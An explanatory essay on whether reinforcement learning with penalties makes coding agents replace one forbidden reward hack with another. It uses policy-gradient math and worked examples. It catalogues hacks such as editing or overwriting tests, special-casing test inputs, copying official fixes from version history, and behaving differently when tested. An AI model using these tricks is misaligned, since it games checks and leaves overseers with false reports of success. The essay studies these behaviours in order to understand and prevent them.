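# Does extensive reinforcement learning make a policy replace forbidden strategies as a planner would?

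## Rewards, penalties and how policy gradients learn

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that train a system by scoring what it does and making higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use it to turn large language models (neural networks that produce text) into agents, which carry out long tasks by issuing commands and reading the results. Software engineering suits the method because a computer can do the scoring. The agent receives a code repository with a reported fault and earns a reward if a set of tests passes at the end. Passing the tests only approximates a correct repair, so the agent can earn reward without doing what the designers meant the task to require, which is called reward hacking. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), an investigation of coding agents, lists known hacks including modifying or deleting tests, writing special cases for the test inputs, and exiting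 early with a success status. Training reinforces each of these just as it would reinforce a real solution.

Suppose developers notice their agent editing the test file, add a penalty for doing so, and continue training. The agent might learn to write working code, or it might learn to defeat the tests another way. The outcome is extinction if the edits disappear and no other exploit replaces them, and substitution if the agent moves to another unwanted way of collecting the reward.

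Blocking one way of cheating often leaves others available. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), a benchmark that measures how readily models exploit test cases, compared agents that could rewrite the tests with agents that could only read them. Read-only access stopped the agents from editing tests, and it worked particularly well on Anthropic's Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly that way. It did not eliminate special-casing or operator overloading (redefining what a comparison such as "equals" does, so that a wrong answer passes). But the models were not trained further under the restriction, so the comparison does not show how training would have changed their behavior.

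### States, policies and returns

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process (defined in Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019, *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*). At each step the system is in a state s and takes an action a. It then receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. For a coding agent, the state is the text so far, including the task description, the commands already issued and their output. The action is the next token (a word or part of a word) or, on a coarser view, the next command or a whole strategy.

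A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. In a language model, the policy is the network's output distribution, which depends on the network's adjustable weights θ. A rollout is one sampled attempt at a task, from start to finish. Its return is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards discounted. Language-model training commonly gives a reward only at the end, in which case the return is the final score.

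The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards. An optimal policy has the highest possible value, and a theorem of Bellman and Dreyfus, which Agarwal and colleagues cite, guarantees that a single policy can achieve this from every starting state. Optimality is defined by the reward as the designers wrote it, so an optimal policy does not account for intentions they left out of the reward.

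A penalty changes that reward. Write R for the task reward and λ for the size of the penalty. The penalised reward is then

R′ = R − λ · 1[listed behaviour detected]

where the bracketed term equals 1 when a detector finds a behaviour on the designers' list and 0 otherwise. An exploit that is missing from the list, or that the detector overlooks, keeps its full reward. The entries can be quite narrow. Among the hacks to flag in *FrogNano* (2026), a project that trains a small coding agent, is the weakening of a test file, but only when the rewritten test would accept behaviour that the reference solution rejects, or when the rewrite removes the force of the check altogether. A separate entry covers patches that add a branch for the one case in the fault report and leave the defect in place.

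Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, trained models on a penalised reward of this form. The model has to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that reaches a target. It can solve the puzzle, override the checking function in the test file, or make the puzzle trivial by changing the numbers or the target in the problem file. A genuine solution earned 1, a pass obtained by tampering earned 1 − p, and a failure earned 0, with p set to 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75. Even under the largest penalty, tampering earned 0.25, so on a puzzle the model could not solve, tampering still earned more than an honest failure. The experiment could show whether a penalty reduces tampering, but it could not test substitution, because the penalty covered both files and a test of substitution needs one known exploit closed and the other left open.

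Designers can also make an exploit worthless without penalising it. *Maco-RL* (2026), another agent-training project, isolated the protected test files and restored them, so that an agent's edits could not affect the final score. An edit then earns no extra reward, and designers have no λ to set.

### Choosing a strategy and adjusting a policy

A planner compares the expected outcomes of the available strategies and picks the best. If someone forbids that strategy, the planner compares the remaining ones and picks the best of those. With good predictions, it can choose a strategy it has never tried.

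A policy gradient method works after the fact. The policy produces rollouts, the reward function scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the weights so that actions with better-than-average results become more likely. Jamieson, in *Policy Gradient Methods, the NPG, CPI & TRPO*, a lecture for a University of Washington course, draws a related distinction within reinforcement learning. Value-based methods estimate how much each action is worth and then act greedily on the estimates, while policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The greedy step resembles a planner's choice, although the estimates behind it may come from experience. (A language model may also weigh up options in the text of a rollout, but that is a property of the policy; the contrast here is with the training method.)

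The policy gradient itself is, up to a constant factor,

∇J = E[∇log π(a|s) · A(s,a)]

J is the expected return, computed here from the penalised reward. ∇ gives the direction of change in the weights that most increases a quantity, so ∇log π(a|s) is the direction that most increases the log-probability of action a in state s. E is an average over the states and actions that the current policy produces. A(s,a), the advantage, is the expected return after taking a in s minus the expected return from s when the policy chooses the action. The update changes the weights to make an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

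The formula lets the algorithm estimate the gradient from sampled rollouts alone, without a model of the environment. In the proof, Jamieson writes the probability of a rollout as a product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on θ. Subtracting a baseline, such as the average return, does not change the expected gradient, because the action probabilities always sum to one. It can make the estimate much less noisy, which matters because an estimate from a single rollout is correct on average but very erratic.

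### An example with four strategies

The following example illustrates the update with invented numbers. A coding agent has four strategies, and its designers have set a penalty of 1 for editing the test file.

| Strategy | Task reward R | Penalised reward R′ | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| S: honest work | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| X: editing the test file | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.099 |
| X′: overwriting the test function at run time | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.000999 |
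| Y: an unrelated exploit | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.000001 |

X′ is a close variant of X that leaves the file untouched, so a detector that looks for edits to the file misses it. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, could exploit a similar loophole in the coding environment of *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, where it was able to overwrite the evaluation tests. Y could be copying the official fix from the repository's version history, as a model did on one task that the *Maco-RL* project examined.

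The starting probabilities matter as much as the rewards, because a policy gradient can directly reinforce only what the policy samples. EleutherAI, a research organisation that works on open language models, similarly argues in a post on indicators of reward hacking that a run is very unlikely to produce a reward hacker if hacks are rare enough relative to the number of completions in the run.

In a simple model of one update, each strategy is a single action with one adjustable score. The softmax function turns the four scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all four exponentials. The gradient for each score is the strategy's probability times its advantage. Before the penalty, the average reward is about 0.640. X has an advantage of +0.360 and S has one of −0.040, so training pushes the agent towards editing tests. With the penalty,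 the average falls to 0.541, and the advantages become +0.059 for S, −0.541 for X, +0.409 for X′ and +0.429 for Y.

Multiplying each advantage by the strategy's probability gives a gradient of +0.0531 for S and −0.0536 for X, but only +0.0004 for X′ and +0.0000004 for Y. Honest work (S) has the smallest positive advantage, yet its gradient is about 130 times that of X′. The probability of X′ even falls slightly in this step, because the four probabilities must add up to one and the growth of S lowers the probability of X′ by more than its own gradient raises it. A planner with the same table would choose Y immediately, whereas a policy gradient first moves towards honest work and, under the conditions of the convergence theorems, eventually reaches Y.

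### Group-based training

Real training has no table of true advantages and must estimate them. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older standard method, trains a second network for the purpose, typically about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each task the algorithm samples a group of rollouts, and the advantage of rollout i is

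A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

When the reward comes only at the end, every token in the rollout receives the same advantage. Incidental steps in a successful rollout therefore gain probability along with the command that earned the reward. GRPO also clips the update, which removes the incentive to move a token's probability beyond a set ratio of its earlier value. DeepSeekMath sampled 64 outputs per question.

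In the four-strategy example, suppose a group of ten rollouts contains nine honest ones (S) and one test edit (X), and each strategy's reward is fixed. Without the penalty, the mean reward is 0.64 and the standard deviation is 0.12, so the test edit has an advantage of +3 and each honest rollout has one of −1/3. With the penalty, the mean is 0.54 and the standard deviation is 0.18, so the test edit has an advantage of −3 and each honest rollout has one of +1/3. The penalty therefore reverses the sign of every advantage without changing its size. X′ and Y do not occur in this group, so the update contains no term for them.

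If all ten rollouts are S, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of the method, because the advantage signal vanishes and learning stagnates when the samples in a group are alike. In the example, the agent would then stay with honest work at 0.60 without trying two exploits worth more than 0.90. In practice, some honest attempts at a task pass and others fail, so the signal seldom vanishes completely. The remaining signal then trains the agent to do honest work better.

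### The KL penalty

Most descriptions of GRPO include one more term, which penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy. The reference is usually the base policy, the policy before reinforcement learning starts. The penalty is β · D_KL(π‖π_ref), where D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) under the current policy. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the current policy puts more weight on outputs to which the reference gives low probability. PPO usually subtracts the penalty from the reward at each token, whereas GRPO includes it as a separate term in the training objective. *DeepSeekMath* describes the penalty in PPO as a way to limit over-optimisation of the reward model, the learned scorer that supplies the reward. *AGPO* (2026), which builds on GRPO for reasoning tasks and search advertising, uses the term to keep the policy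 from straying too far from its initial distribution.

Unlike the penalty λ on a listed behaviour, this KL penalty applies to every departure from the reference, good or bad, and needs no detector. It can also change which strategy has the highest net reward. *DeepSeekMath* uses a coefficient of β = 0.04. For simplicity, this example applies the penalty once per strategy, although GRPO averages it over tokens. A policy that always did honest work would incur a penalty of 0.004, since the base policy does so nine times in ten. The penalty would be 0.28 for always choosing X′ and 0.55 for always choosing Y. Before the penalty, the reward for X′ is 0.35 higher than for S, and the reward for Y is 0.37 higher. With these numbers, the KL penalty makes the remote exploit Y worse than S but leaves the close variant X′ better, purely because the base policy already produced X′ more often.

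DeepSeekMath also tests an iterative version of GRPO that replaces the reference with the current policy at the beginning of each round. The penalty then measures only how far the policy has moved since the last replacement, so the policy can move far from its base over several rounds while the penalty in each stays small.

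## What a planner does when its best strategy is forbidden

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what their designers intend), predicted how a planner would respond to a ban on its best strategy. In *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the reference site Arbital, he describes a system that ranks X as the best thing to do, and designers who add a penalty that they believe covers everything like X. The system's new best option may then be X′, the strategy most similar to X that does not trigger the penalty.

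The article's example is an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it finds other ways to make people happy, and the designers respond to each with a new penalty.

| Plan the system arrives at | Designers' response |
|---|---|
| Give people heroin | A penalty of 100 for administering heroin |
| Give people cocaine | Penalties for the other drugs on the current prohibited list |
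| Develop a happiness drug that is on no list | A penalty for forcibly administering any psychoactive drug |
| Build a separate machine that administers heroin | The same penalty for machines in general |
| Pay humans to administer heroin | The same penalty for involuntary administration by anyone |
| Advertise heroin so that people take it voluntarily | A penalty for persuading people to use drugs |
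| Alter brains so that they produce extreme amounts of their own opiates | None, because the designers can no longer edit the system against its will |

Between the last two plans, the system goes back to taking out the garbage, and the designers see no sign of a problem. The article's notation allows for such intervals. In round i, the system maximises a utility function U_i and reaches an optimum X_i that the designers dislike. They add a penalty P_i, which gives a new function U_{i+1}, and the system settles on an acceptable optimum. Then it gains more options, and the optimum of U_{i+1} moves to X_{i+1}, which differs from X_i by about the amount needed to avoid P_i.

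The four-strategy coding example can reproduce this pattern. Suppose the planner knows only honest work (S, worth 0.60) and editing the test file (X, worth 1.00 before the penalty and 0 after it). The penalty makes S the best option, so the planner stops editing the file, and to the designers this looks like extinction. If the planner later learns that it can overwrite the test function at run time (X′, worth 0.95), it switches to X′ at once, even though the reward has not changed since the penalty was added.

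A planner can do all this without secretly liking the forbidden strategy. An earlier version of the article, in the edit history on LessWrong, says explicitly that the designers have removed the system's top-ranked strategy, and the next one happens to share the features they disliked.

### Three preconditions

Yudkowsky expects the problem only if the system chooses actions for their consequences, or runs some other search in which the criteria that favor a strategy X would also favor a similar X′. For example, if heroin serves the system's goal because it produces happiness, cocaine serves it too.

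The domain must also be rich. The AI Alignment Forum's *rich domain* defines a domain as rich, relative to human intelligence, when its space of strategies is too large and irregular for people to find all the best ones and its known rules do not let them easily rule out particular outcomes. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* gives the example of a chess game between real players, who can also bribe or drug their opponent or switch the pieces while nobody is looking. A coding agent's environment is similar. The tests run inside an interpreter, on a file system, beside a version history, and each of these offers ways to pass the tests without fixing the reported fault.

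Finally, the designers must be unable to specify completely what they value. Arbital compares this to the word "poisonous", which is a single concept to a person but corresponds to a very complicated region in the space of possible molecules. A few labelled examples of bad strategies are unlikely to define such a region. But in chess played strictly by the rules, people can state exactly which final positions count as a win, even though they can't identify every winning move, so a strong program doesn't need an endless series of patches. A weak program might need them, and Arbital imagines one that keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board for some strange reason, then starts moving it to the left edge once the programmers forbid the right.

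Tic-tac-toe is not a rich domain, so a planner's replacement for a forbidden strategy cannot surprise its designers. If they penalise playing in the centre, the planner moves to its next-best option among the other eight squares, all of which the designers can check in advance. The centre lies on four winning lines, each corner on three and each side square on two, so the penalty doesn't miss any square that works almost exactly like the centre.

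Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, commented under the article that he did not expect anyone to build a system that maximises something while an ad hoc penalty rules out the bad solutions, because the design "looks totally doomed". Yudkowsky thought they disagreed about whether advanced agents would maximise anything over a rich space. Khalifa and colleagues used a penalised reward of the form Christiano doubted, but as a training signal rather than a planner's goal. Treating the two alike requires the further argument about convergence.

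### Patches in evolutionary search

A search can meet the first precondition without planning, as evolutionary algorithms do. These programs copy candidate solutions with random variations and keep the ones that score well. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers in the field. In one, Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, and scored them by the highest point their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall, motionless towers. He changed the score to the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Evolution then produced a creature with a heavy head on a long thin pole, which kicked its foot off the ground and somersaulted, raising the foot high without jumping. Both exploits depend on being tall, so the second is closely related to the first.

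In another case, physicists wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the algorithm placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists patched their energy model to prevent this. The algorithm's next results also had very low energies but violated a different physical law, and the physicists then ended the collaboration. The second strategy exploited another gap in the same simulator, but it may have had nothing else in common with the first.

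Patching also worked quite often. GenProg, a program that repairs faulty code by evolution, "fixed" a sorting program by making it always return an empty list, which the tests did not count as out of order. When the researchers limited processor time, GenProg produced programs that slept forever. Lehman and colleagues report that, in all the GenProg cases they describe, changing the scoring or banning certain behaviours eventually led to properly repaired programs. They chose their stories from 90 submissions for being surprising, so the collection shows that search can repeatedly replace one forbidden strategy with another, but not how often this happens.

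More recent systems still find such gaps. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary system in which a language model writes the variations, to 67 mathematical problems. It sometimes exploited flaws in the scoring, such as when the checker tested a condition like positivity only at a discrete set of points. The paper cites this as a reason to build robust checkers but does not trace what the system did after each repair.

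### The next-best strategy and the nearest one

A planner's choice under a penalty is simply

a* = argmax R′(a)

the strategy a with the highest penalised reward. If a* is another exploit, the result is substitution. If it is honest work, the result is extinction. Nothing in the formula refers to the strategy that the designers penalised, so resemblance to X does not count in a strategy's favour.

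In the running example, the next-best strategy is the unrelated exploit Y (0.97), while the nearest unblocked strategy is X′ (0.95). Designers who expected the planner to switch to the nearest one might respond to X by searching for other ways to tamper with tests. They could block X′ and every similar strategy without changing what the planner does, because it would choose Y anyway.

Even so, the two often coincide. Stuart Armstrong argues in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* that a maximiser attempts a behaviour only if it has high value, so other high-value behaviours are probably close by. (He has since commented that he no longer really agrees with the post, without saying which part.) The usual reason is that similar strategies earn reward in the same way. For example, editing a test file and overwriting the test function both make the check pass regardless of the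 code.

The argument has a mathematical counterpart. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write the value of a policy as

J(π) = Σ R(s,a) · F^π(s,a)

where F^π(s,a) is the visit count, the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. The sum runs over all states and actions. Value is therefore linear in the visit counts, and two policies can differ in value by at most the largest absolute reward times the total difference between their counts. Policies that do nearly the same things nearly as often must earn nearly the same task reward. A penalty is the exception, because it can separate two almost identical policies by the full λ if only one of them triggers the detector.

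Applying this to a language model requires a coarse description of states. If the state is the entire text so far, two rollouts that differ in one early token never share a state again, and the bound becomes useless. But similar-looking text is not enough to count two states as the same, because a command that edits the test file and the same command with a misspelt path look almost alike, and only one of them earns any reward.

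Where the bound applies, it limits how much less reward a close variant can earn than X, but a different strategy may still beat that variant. X′ is worth 0.05 less than X, so any strategy worth between 0.95 and 1.00 beats it, as Y does. The more variants of X the domain contains, the smaller the gap between X and the best of them is likely to be. If one were worth 0.99, the planner would choose it over Y. This is a reason to expect planners to choose close variants in rich domains, but it does not prove that they always will.

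### Detection and the size of the penalty

Suppose the detector catches an edit to the test file with probability q, instead of every time as assumed so far. The expected penalised reward of X is then 1 − qλ, so the planner prefers X to Y, which earns 0.97, as long as qλ is below 0.03. With a penalty of λ = 1, the detection probability has to exceed 3% before the planner stops editing tests. With λ = 0.1 it has to exceed 30%, and with λ = 0.02 the planner keeps editing tests even if every edit is caught.

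The 0.03 is the gap between X and the best alternative, so the detection rate that designers need depends on what else the planner can do. For a penalty of 1:

| Best alternative to X | Detection rate above which the planner gives up X |
|---|---|
| Y, worth 0.97 | 3% |
| X′, worth 0.95, after the designers have closed Y | 5% |
| S, worth 0.60, after they have closed Y and X′ | 40% |

A very poor detector is enough to move the planner from one exploit to another of nearly equal value, but moving it to honest work takes a much better detector. This may mislead designers who judge a penalty by whether the listed behaviour disappears, because the behaviour disappears most easily when a good substitute exists. If the agent cannot solve a task honestly and has no other exploit, its alternative is worth 0. To deter the agent, the expected penalty must then exceed the whole reward of 1, which it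 never did in the experiment by Khalifa and colleagues.

Raising λ can make up for weak detection. A penalty of 10 lowers the last figure in the table from 40% to 4%. But once the planner has switched from X to an exploit that the detector never catches, a larger penalty has no further effect.

A large penalty also makes false alarms more harmful. If the detector wrongly flags honest work with probability f, honest work is worth 0.60 − fλ. With λ at 10 and f at 7%, that is −0.10, so an agent does better by doing nothing, which earns 0 and never raises an alarm. *RLVP* (2026), which studies penalties on verifiably bad actions in agent training, describes a related "inaction trap". If the penalty is the only signal, the easiest way to avoid it is to stop acting. When agents were trained on the penalty alone, task success fell to zero in every run. The next-best strategy can therefore be to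 do nothing, rather than to work honestly or use an exploit.

A planner can also look for the version of X that the detector catches least often, since detection rates can vary between versions of a strategy. Evolution has found such versions too. In another account from Lehman and colleagues, Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving faster replication. He tested each mutant in an isolated environment and eliminated any that copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop replicating during the test. He then made the inputs resemble the normal environment, and the organisms began to perform replication-boosting tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could then replicate faster outside it. Ofria solved the problem by dropping the separate test and tracking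 replication rates along each lineage in the main environment.

### Whether a longer list can make the reward safe

Designers could respond to all this by extending the list of penalties. Skalse and colleagues examine how far any imperfect reward can be trusted. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

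Moving from π to π′ then raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. A proxy reward (a stand-in for what the owner values) that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the owner's count. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning just the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the other two cleaned.

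Skalse and colleagues' main theorem covers stochastic policies, which can choose actions with any probabilities. They prove that if neither reward is constant over the set of all such policies and the pair is unhackable, the two rewards must rank every policy in the same order. A proxy that departs from the true ranking is therefore unsafe to optimise without limit, because some improvement on the proxy makes the true result worse. The exception is a constant proxy, which gives the system nothing to optimise. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not remove the problem.

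The result holds because a policy's value is linear in its visit counts, so each reward divides the space of visit counts into parallel layers of equal value. If the two rewards' layers are not parallel to each other, some small step raises value under one reward and lowers it under the other. Stochastic policies fill the space, so a policy exists at the end of that step. A finite set of policies covers only separate points and may have none in such a direction. Skalse and colleagues show that a finite set always allows some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small omission in this second theorem, which also requires that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line.

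In the running example, a penalised reward can be hackable, as the theorem requires, even though a planner would choose honest work every time. Suppose the designers list all three exploits, detect them perfectly and set the penalty at 1. The penalised rewards are then 0.60 for honest work (S), 0 for X, −0.05 for X′ and −0.03 for Y. Suppose also that the true value is 0.60 for honest work and 0 for any exploit. No pair of the four pure strategies is hackable, but a pair that includes a mixture can be. A policy that works honestly 5% of the time and uses X′ otherwise has a penalised reward of −0.0175 and a true value of 0.03. Switching from that policy to X alone raises the penalised reward to 0 but lowers the true value to 0, so this pair is hackable.

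The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee about every possible improvement, but for a planner only the top of the ranking has to be right. Skalse and colleagues call hackability "far from a guarantee of hacking" and cite a result of Leike and colleagues that, for any desired behaviour, some reward function makes it optimal. A list of penalties can succeed if it covers every exploit that would otherwise beat honest work, which in the example means every exploit worth more than 0.60. The designers could check this in tic-tac-toe, but they cannot in a rich domain. If they miss even one such exploit, the planner will still choose an exploit over honest work.

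A planner can also choose the wrong replacement because its model of the environment is inaccurate. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a similar result for such planners. Over large sets of policies, they almost always rank some pair in the wrong order. If the coding planner overestimated X′ at 0.98, it would mistakenly choose X′, the nearest strategy, over Y.

### Listing what is permitted

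Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers have to limit either the set of possible policies or the amount of optimisation, unless they give up optimising a reward. Yudkowsky's proposal would limit the set by having designers list the kinds of strategy a system may use, instead of allowing everything except the kinds they have banned.

Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* describes how a system might learn such a list from examples. Suppose someone accepts the numbers 3, 5, 13 and 19 and rejects 4, 14 and 28. Both "all odd numbers" and "odd numbers between 3 and 19" fit these answers, but the first also includes enormous numbers unlike any of the examples. A conservative learner looks for a simple rule that covers as few cases as possible. Given five examples of safe burritos, it should produce a sixth much like them, without its designers having to think of every poison to exclude.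 Conservative planning applies the same idea to methods, so the system would buy ingredients and cook them rather than build molecular machinery to make the burrito.

A coding agent under this rule could make only changes that resemble repairs its designers had accepted before. That would exclude test edits, run-time overwriting and copying from the version history, even if the designers had never thought of the last two. It would also exclude legitimate repairs that are unfamiliar. If the agent could solve 70% of tasks by some legitimate method absent from the examples, and 60% by the familiar ones, the rule would lower its success rate by 10 percentage points. Arbital suggests that a system could flag an unusual step and ask the user to approve it. This recovers some of the loss, but it takes human attention and relies on the user to recognise a bad step.

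The permitted category can also contain exploits. Arbital warns that strong optimisation may find a dangerous instance inside even a simple, conservative concept. For example, a rule that allows edits to the source code but not the tests still permits code that special-cases the test inputs, as in *ImpossibleBench*. Designers can narrow the category further, but each time they risk excluding real repairs that add a branch for an unusual input.

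## The convergence argument, premise by premise

Policy gradient training does not compare strategies as a planner does, so Yudkowsky's prediction carries over to a trained policy only if training reaches the same place by another route. The convergence argument claims that it does:

1. After the penalty, some unwanted strategy has the highest penalised reward.
2. Given enough exploration and optimisation, policy gradient methods approach the optimal policy for the penalised reward.
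3. So the policy that training approaches uses that unwanted strategy.
4. Large training runs come close to this limit, or come closer to it as developers spend more compute.
5. So the policies that these runs produce substitute as a planner would.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 are premises, and the other two are inferences. The limit is the policy that training would approach if it continued forever under the conditions of a convergence theorem. In the four-strategy example, the unrelated exploit Y has the highest penalised reward (0.97), so if the argument is right, a long enough run ends with the agent using Y.

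### Where the argument comes from

The five steps are a reconstruction, because no standard statement of the whole argument seems to exist.

The idea behind step 1 is Yudkowsky's. Policy gradient training is a search through possible policies, so, like evolution, it can meet his first precondition on Arbital even if the policy itself never plans. The precondition may be this broad partly because of his exchange with Christiano, which ended with Yudkowsky promising to add that the problem also arises from "bounded maximizing on a rich domain". But in the article, Yudkowsky says only that a blocked search "may happen upon" a similar strategy, not how long that takes or how widely the search has to explore.

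Armstrong's version, in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, starts from an AI that already maximises a reward R. Steps 2 to 4 have to establish that a system developers have merely trained with R also maximises it.

Those steps appear, usually one at a time, in a long dispute over whether trained agents optimise reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a post that tries to unify the competing views, describes one camp as expecting powerful AIs to pursue reward for its own sake. The other camp answers that reward builds up a collection of responses, each tied to certain contexts. People who expect reward to dominate often argue that if one policy earns more than another, gradient descent pushes strongly towards it. That argument gives the direction of the push, but every real run could still stop well short of the optimum. Some critics accept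 that training to convergence might produce a reward maximiser but deny that anyone will ever train that way, in effect accepting step 2 and rejecting step 4. Others object that no real agent explores as the theorems require.

### Beating the best honest policy

Step 1 holds only if the unwanted strategy beats the best honest policy that the network can represent. In the example, honest work earns 0.60 and two exploits earn more than 0.90, but training improves honest work too. The optimal policy is the best of everything the network could do, which might include repairing 98% of the faults, and honest work would then beat both exploits. Because step 2 assumes unlimited training, step 1 should not use the agent's present success rate.

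Some exploits would still meet this stricter criterion. *The behavioral selection model* considers a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model. Some of the tests are wrong and fail correct code, so an agent that passed both the right and wrong tests would earn more than one that always wrote correct code.

Suppose that 5% of tasks have wrong tests and that a perfect programmer passes all the others, for an average of 0.95. If Y earns 0.97 on every task, using it everywhere beats honest work everywhere. A policy that can recognise the faulty tasks does better still, averaging 0.9985 by using Y on those tasks and working honestly on the rest. The optimal policy therefore substitutes on only one task in twenty. If an exploit and honest work earn exactly the same reward, an optimal policy can use any mixture of the two.

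To test step 1, designers can search their training environment for exploits, score them under the penalised reward, and compare those scores with the best honest performance of any available system. In a rich domain, failing to find an exploit is weak evidence that none exists.

### The reward that training actually optimises

Step 2 depends on convergence theorems, each with its own conditions on exploration and on the form of the policy. It also depends on what the algorithm is optimising. If training includes a KL penalty with coefficient β, the optimal policy no longer maximises R′ alone. It is

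π*(a) ∝ π_ref(a) · exp(R′(a)/β)

where π_ref is the reference policy and the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. A strategy's share grows exponentially with its reward, but in proportion to how often the reference policy already used it.

We again apply the formula once per strategy, with β = 0.04 and the starting probabilities as the reference. This gives X′ a probability of about 87%, honest work 12% and Y 0.1%. The policy at the limit mostly uses X′ rather than Y because the base policy produced X′ about a thousand times as often. Y overtakes X′ only if β is below about 0.003. So a KL penalty can make the policy more likely to use the nearest unblocked strategy than the next-best one, in which case the exploit in step 3 has to be different from the one in step 1.

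*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* shows that a KL penalty does not reliably control an advanced agent if the base policy is a Bayesian predictive model of a trusted policy. Such a model weighs many hypotheses about what the trusted policy would do next. The paper also warns that a reward that departs only rarely from the designers' true aims can still lead to very bad behaviour.

Researchers can test step 2 directly in an experiment small enough to list every strategy and its reward. They can work out the optimal policy in advance, train a policy until it stops changing, and compare the two.

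### A run that stops before the switch

Steps 1 to 3 can all be true while step 4 is false. A simpler version of the example, with only honest work (0.60) and Y (0.97), shows this. It has no KL penalty, and Y starts with a probability of one in a million. As before, each strategy has one score, and every update adds the exact gradient to the scores. With two strategies and exact gradients, training is certain to approach a policy that always uses Y.

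Let y be the probability of Y. The gradient raises the score of Y by 0.37 · y(1 − y) and lowers the score of honest work by the same amount, so each update raises the log-odds of Y by

0.74 · y(1 − y)

While y is tiny, each update increases it only slightly. 1/y has to fall from a million, and in this phase it falls by about 0.74 per update.

| Updates | Probability of Y | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|
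| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.370 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 993,000 | 0.370 |
| 1,300,000 | 1 in 38,000 | 0.370 |
| 1,351,000 | 1 in 280 | 0.369 |
| 1,352,000 | 99.8% | 0.001 |

The optimality gap is the difference in expected penalised reward between the optimal policy and the trained one. After 1.3 million updates, the gap has hardly changed, and the agent still works honestly on almost every task. Then, within about a thousand updates, the agent switches nearly completely to Y. If Y had started at one in a thousand and earned 0.95, as X′ does, it would have reached a probability of one half after only about 1,450 updates.

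Developers who stopped this run at a million updates would have an honest agent, even though the policy converges to an exploit in the limit. The trend could also badly mislead them, because doubling the run from 500,000 updates to a million makes no noticeable difference, while training for another 36% makes the policy switch to the exploit. More compute does bring the policy closer to the limit here, but the reward curves of shorter runs would show almost no sign of it.

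These numbers depend on the step size, and real training differs in ways that can speed up the switch or prevent it. A real run estimates the gradient from samples and may never sample Y. But a network shares its weights across tasks, so an exploit learned on an easy task may become more likely on others.

*The behavioral selection model* suggests that incomplete optimisation is normal for current systems, and that many models probably finish reinforcement learning without some reward hacks that training would in theory favour, because they never explored them. It expects the same of dangerously capable systems. It compares the outcome to Bayesian updating, with the base policy's tendencies as the prior and training as the evidence. The likely result is a sample from the posterior, which need not be the option the evidence favoured most. The post also expects imitation learned in pretraining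 to matter less as developers apply more reinforcement learning, which supports the weaker form of step 4. These are judgements, and the post does not measure how far any training run was from its optimum.

A limit also requires a fixed reward and a fixed distribution of tasks, but developers change both. They test models on signals that they hold back from training, and adjust the training when they dislike the results. If they find Y in such a test and penalise it, the next run has a different optimum. A long series of runs may therefore use enormous amounts of compute without approaching the limit of any one of them.

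Testing step 4 would require environments with a known exploit that earns more reward than doing the task as intended. Researchers could measure how much of the available reward the policy fails to collect, and whether that amount shrinks in longer training runs.

### What it means to substitute as a planner would

Step 5 can be read as three different conclusions:

- On the training tasks, the policy does what a planner would do.
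- The policy contains a planning process, which predicts the outcomes of several strategies and compares them.
- When someone blocks a strategy after training, the policy finds a new substitute without being retrained.

Steps 1 to 4 support at most the claim about behaviour on the training tasks. *Physics of RL*, a post that models how training could produce reasoning about reward, explains why such reasoning need not appear even after an infinitely long run. In the extreme case, the policy memorises a lookup table of good actions for every training environment.

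Such a table has one row for each state that can occur in training, and each row holds the action with the highest expected return. With a fixed set of tasks no policy can earn more, so its optimality gap is zero. In the coding example its entry is Y. Suppose that Y works by copying the official fix from the version history, and that the designers close exploits once training has finished. A planner that knows about each change and a lookup table would then behave as follows:

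| Change after training | Planner | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|
| None | Y, earning 0.97 | Y, earning 0.97 |
| The version history is gone | X′, earning 0.95 | Y, earning 0 |
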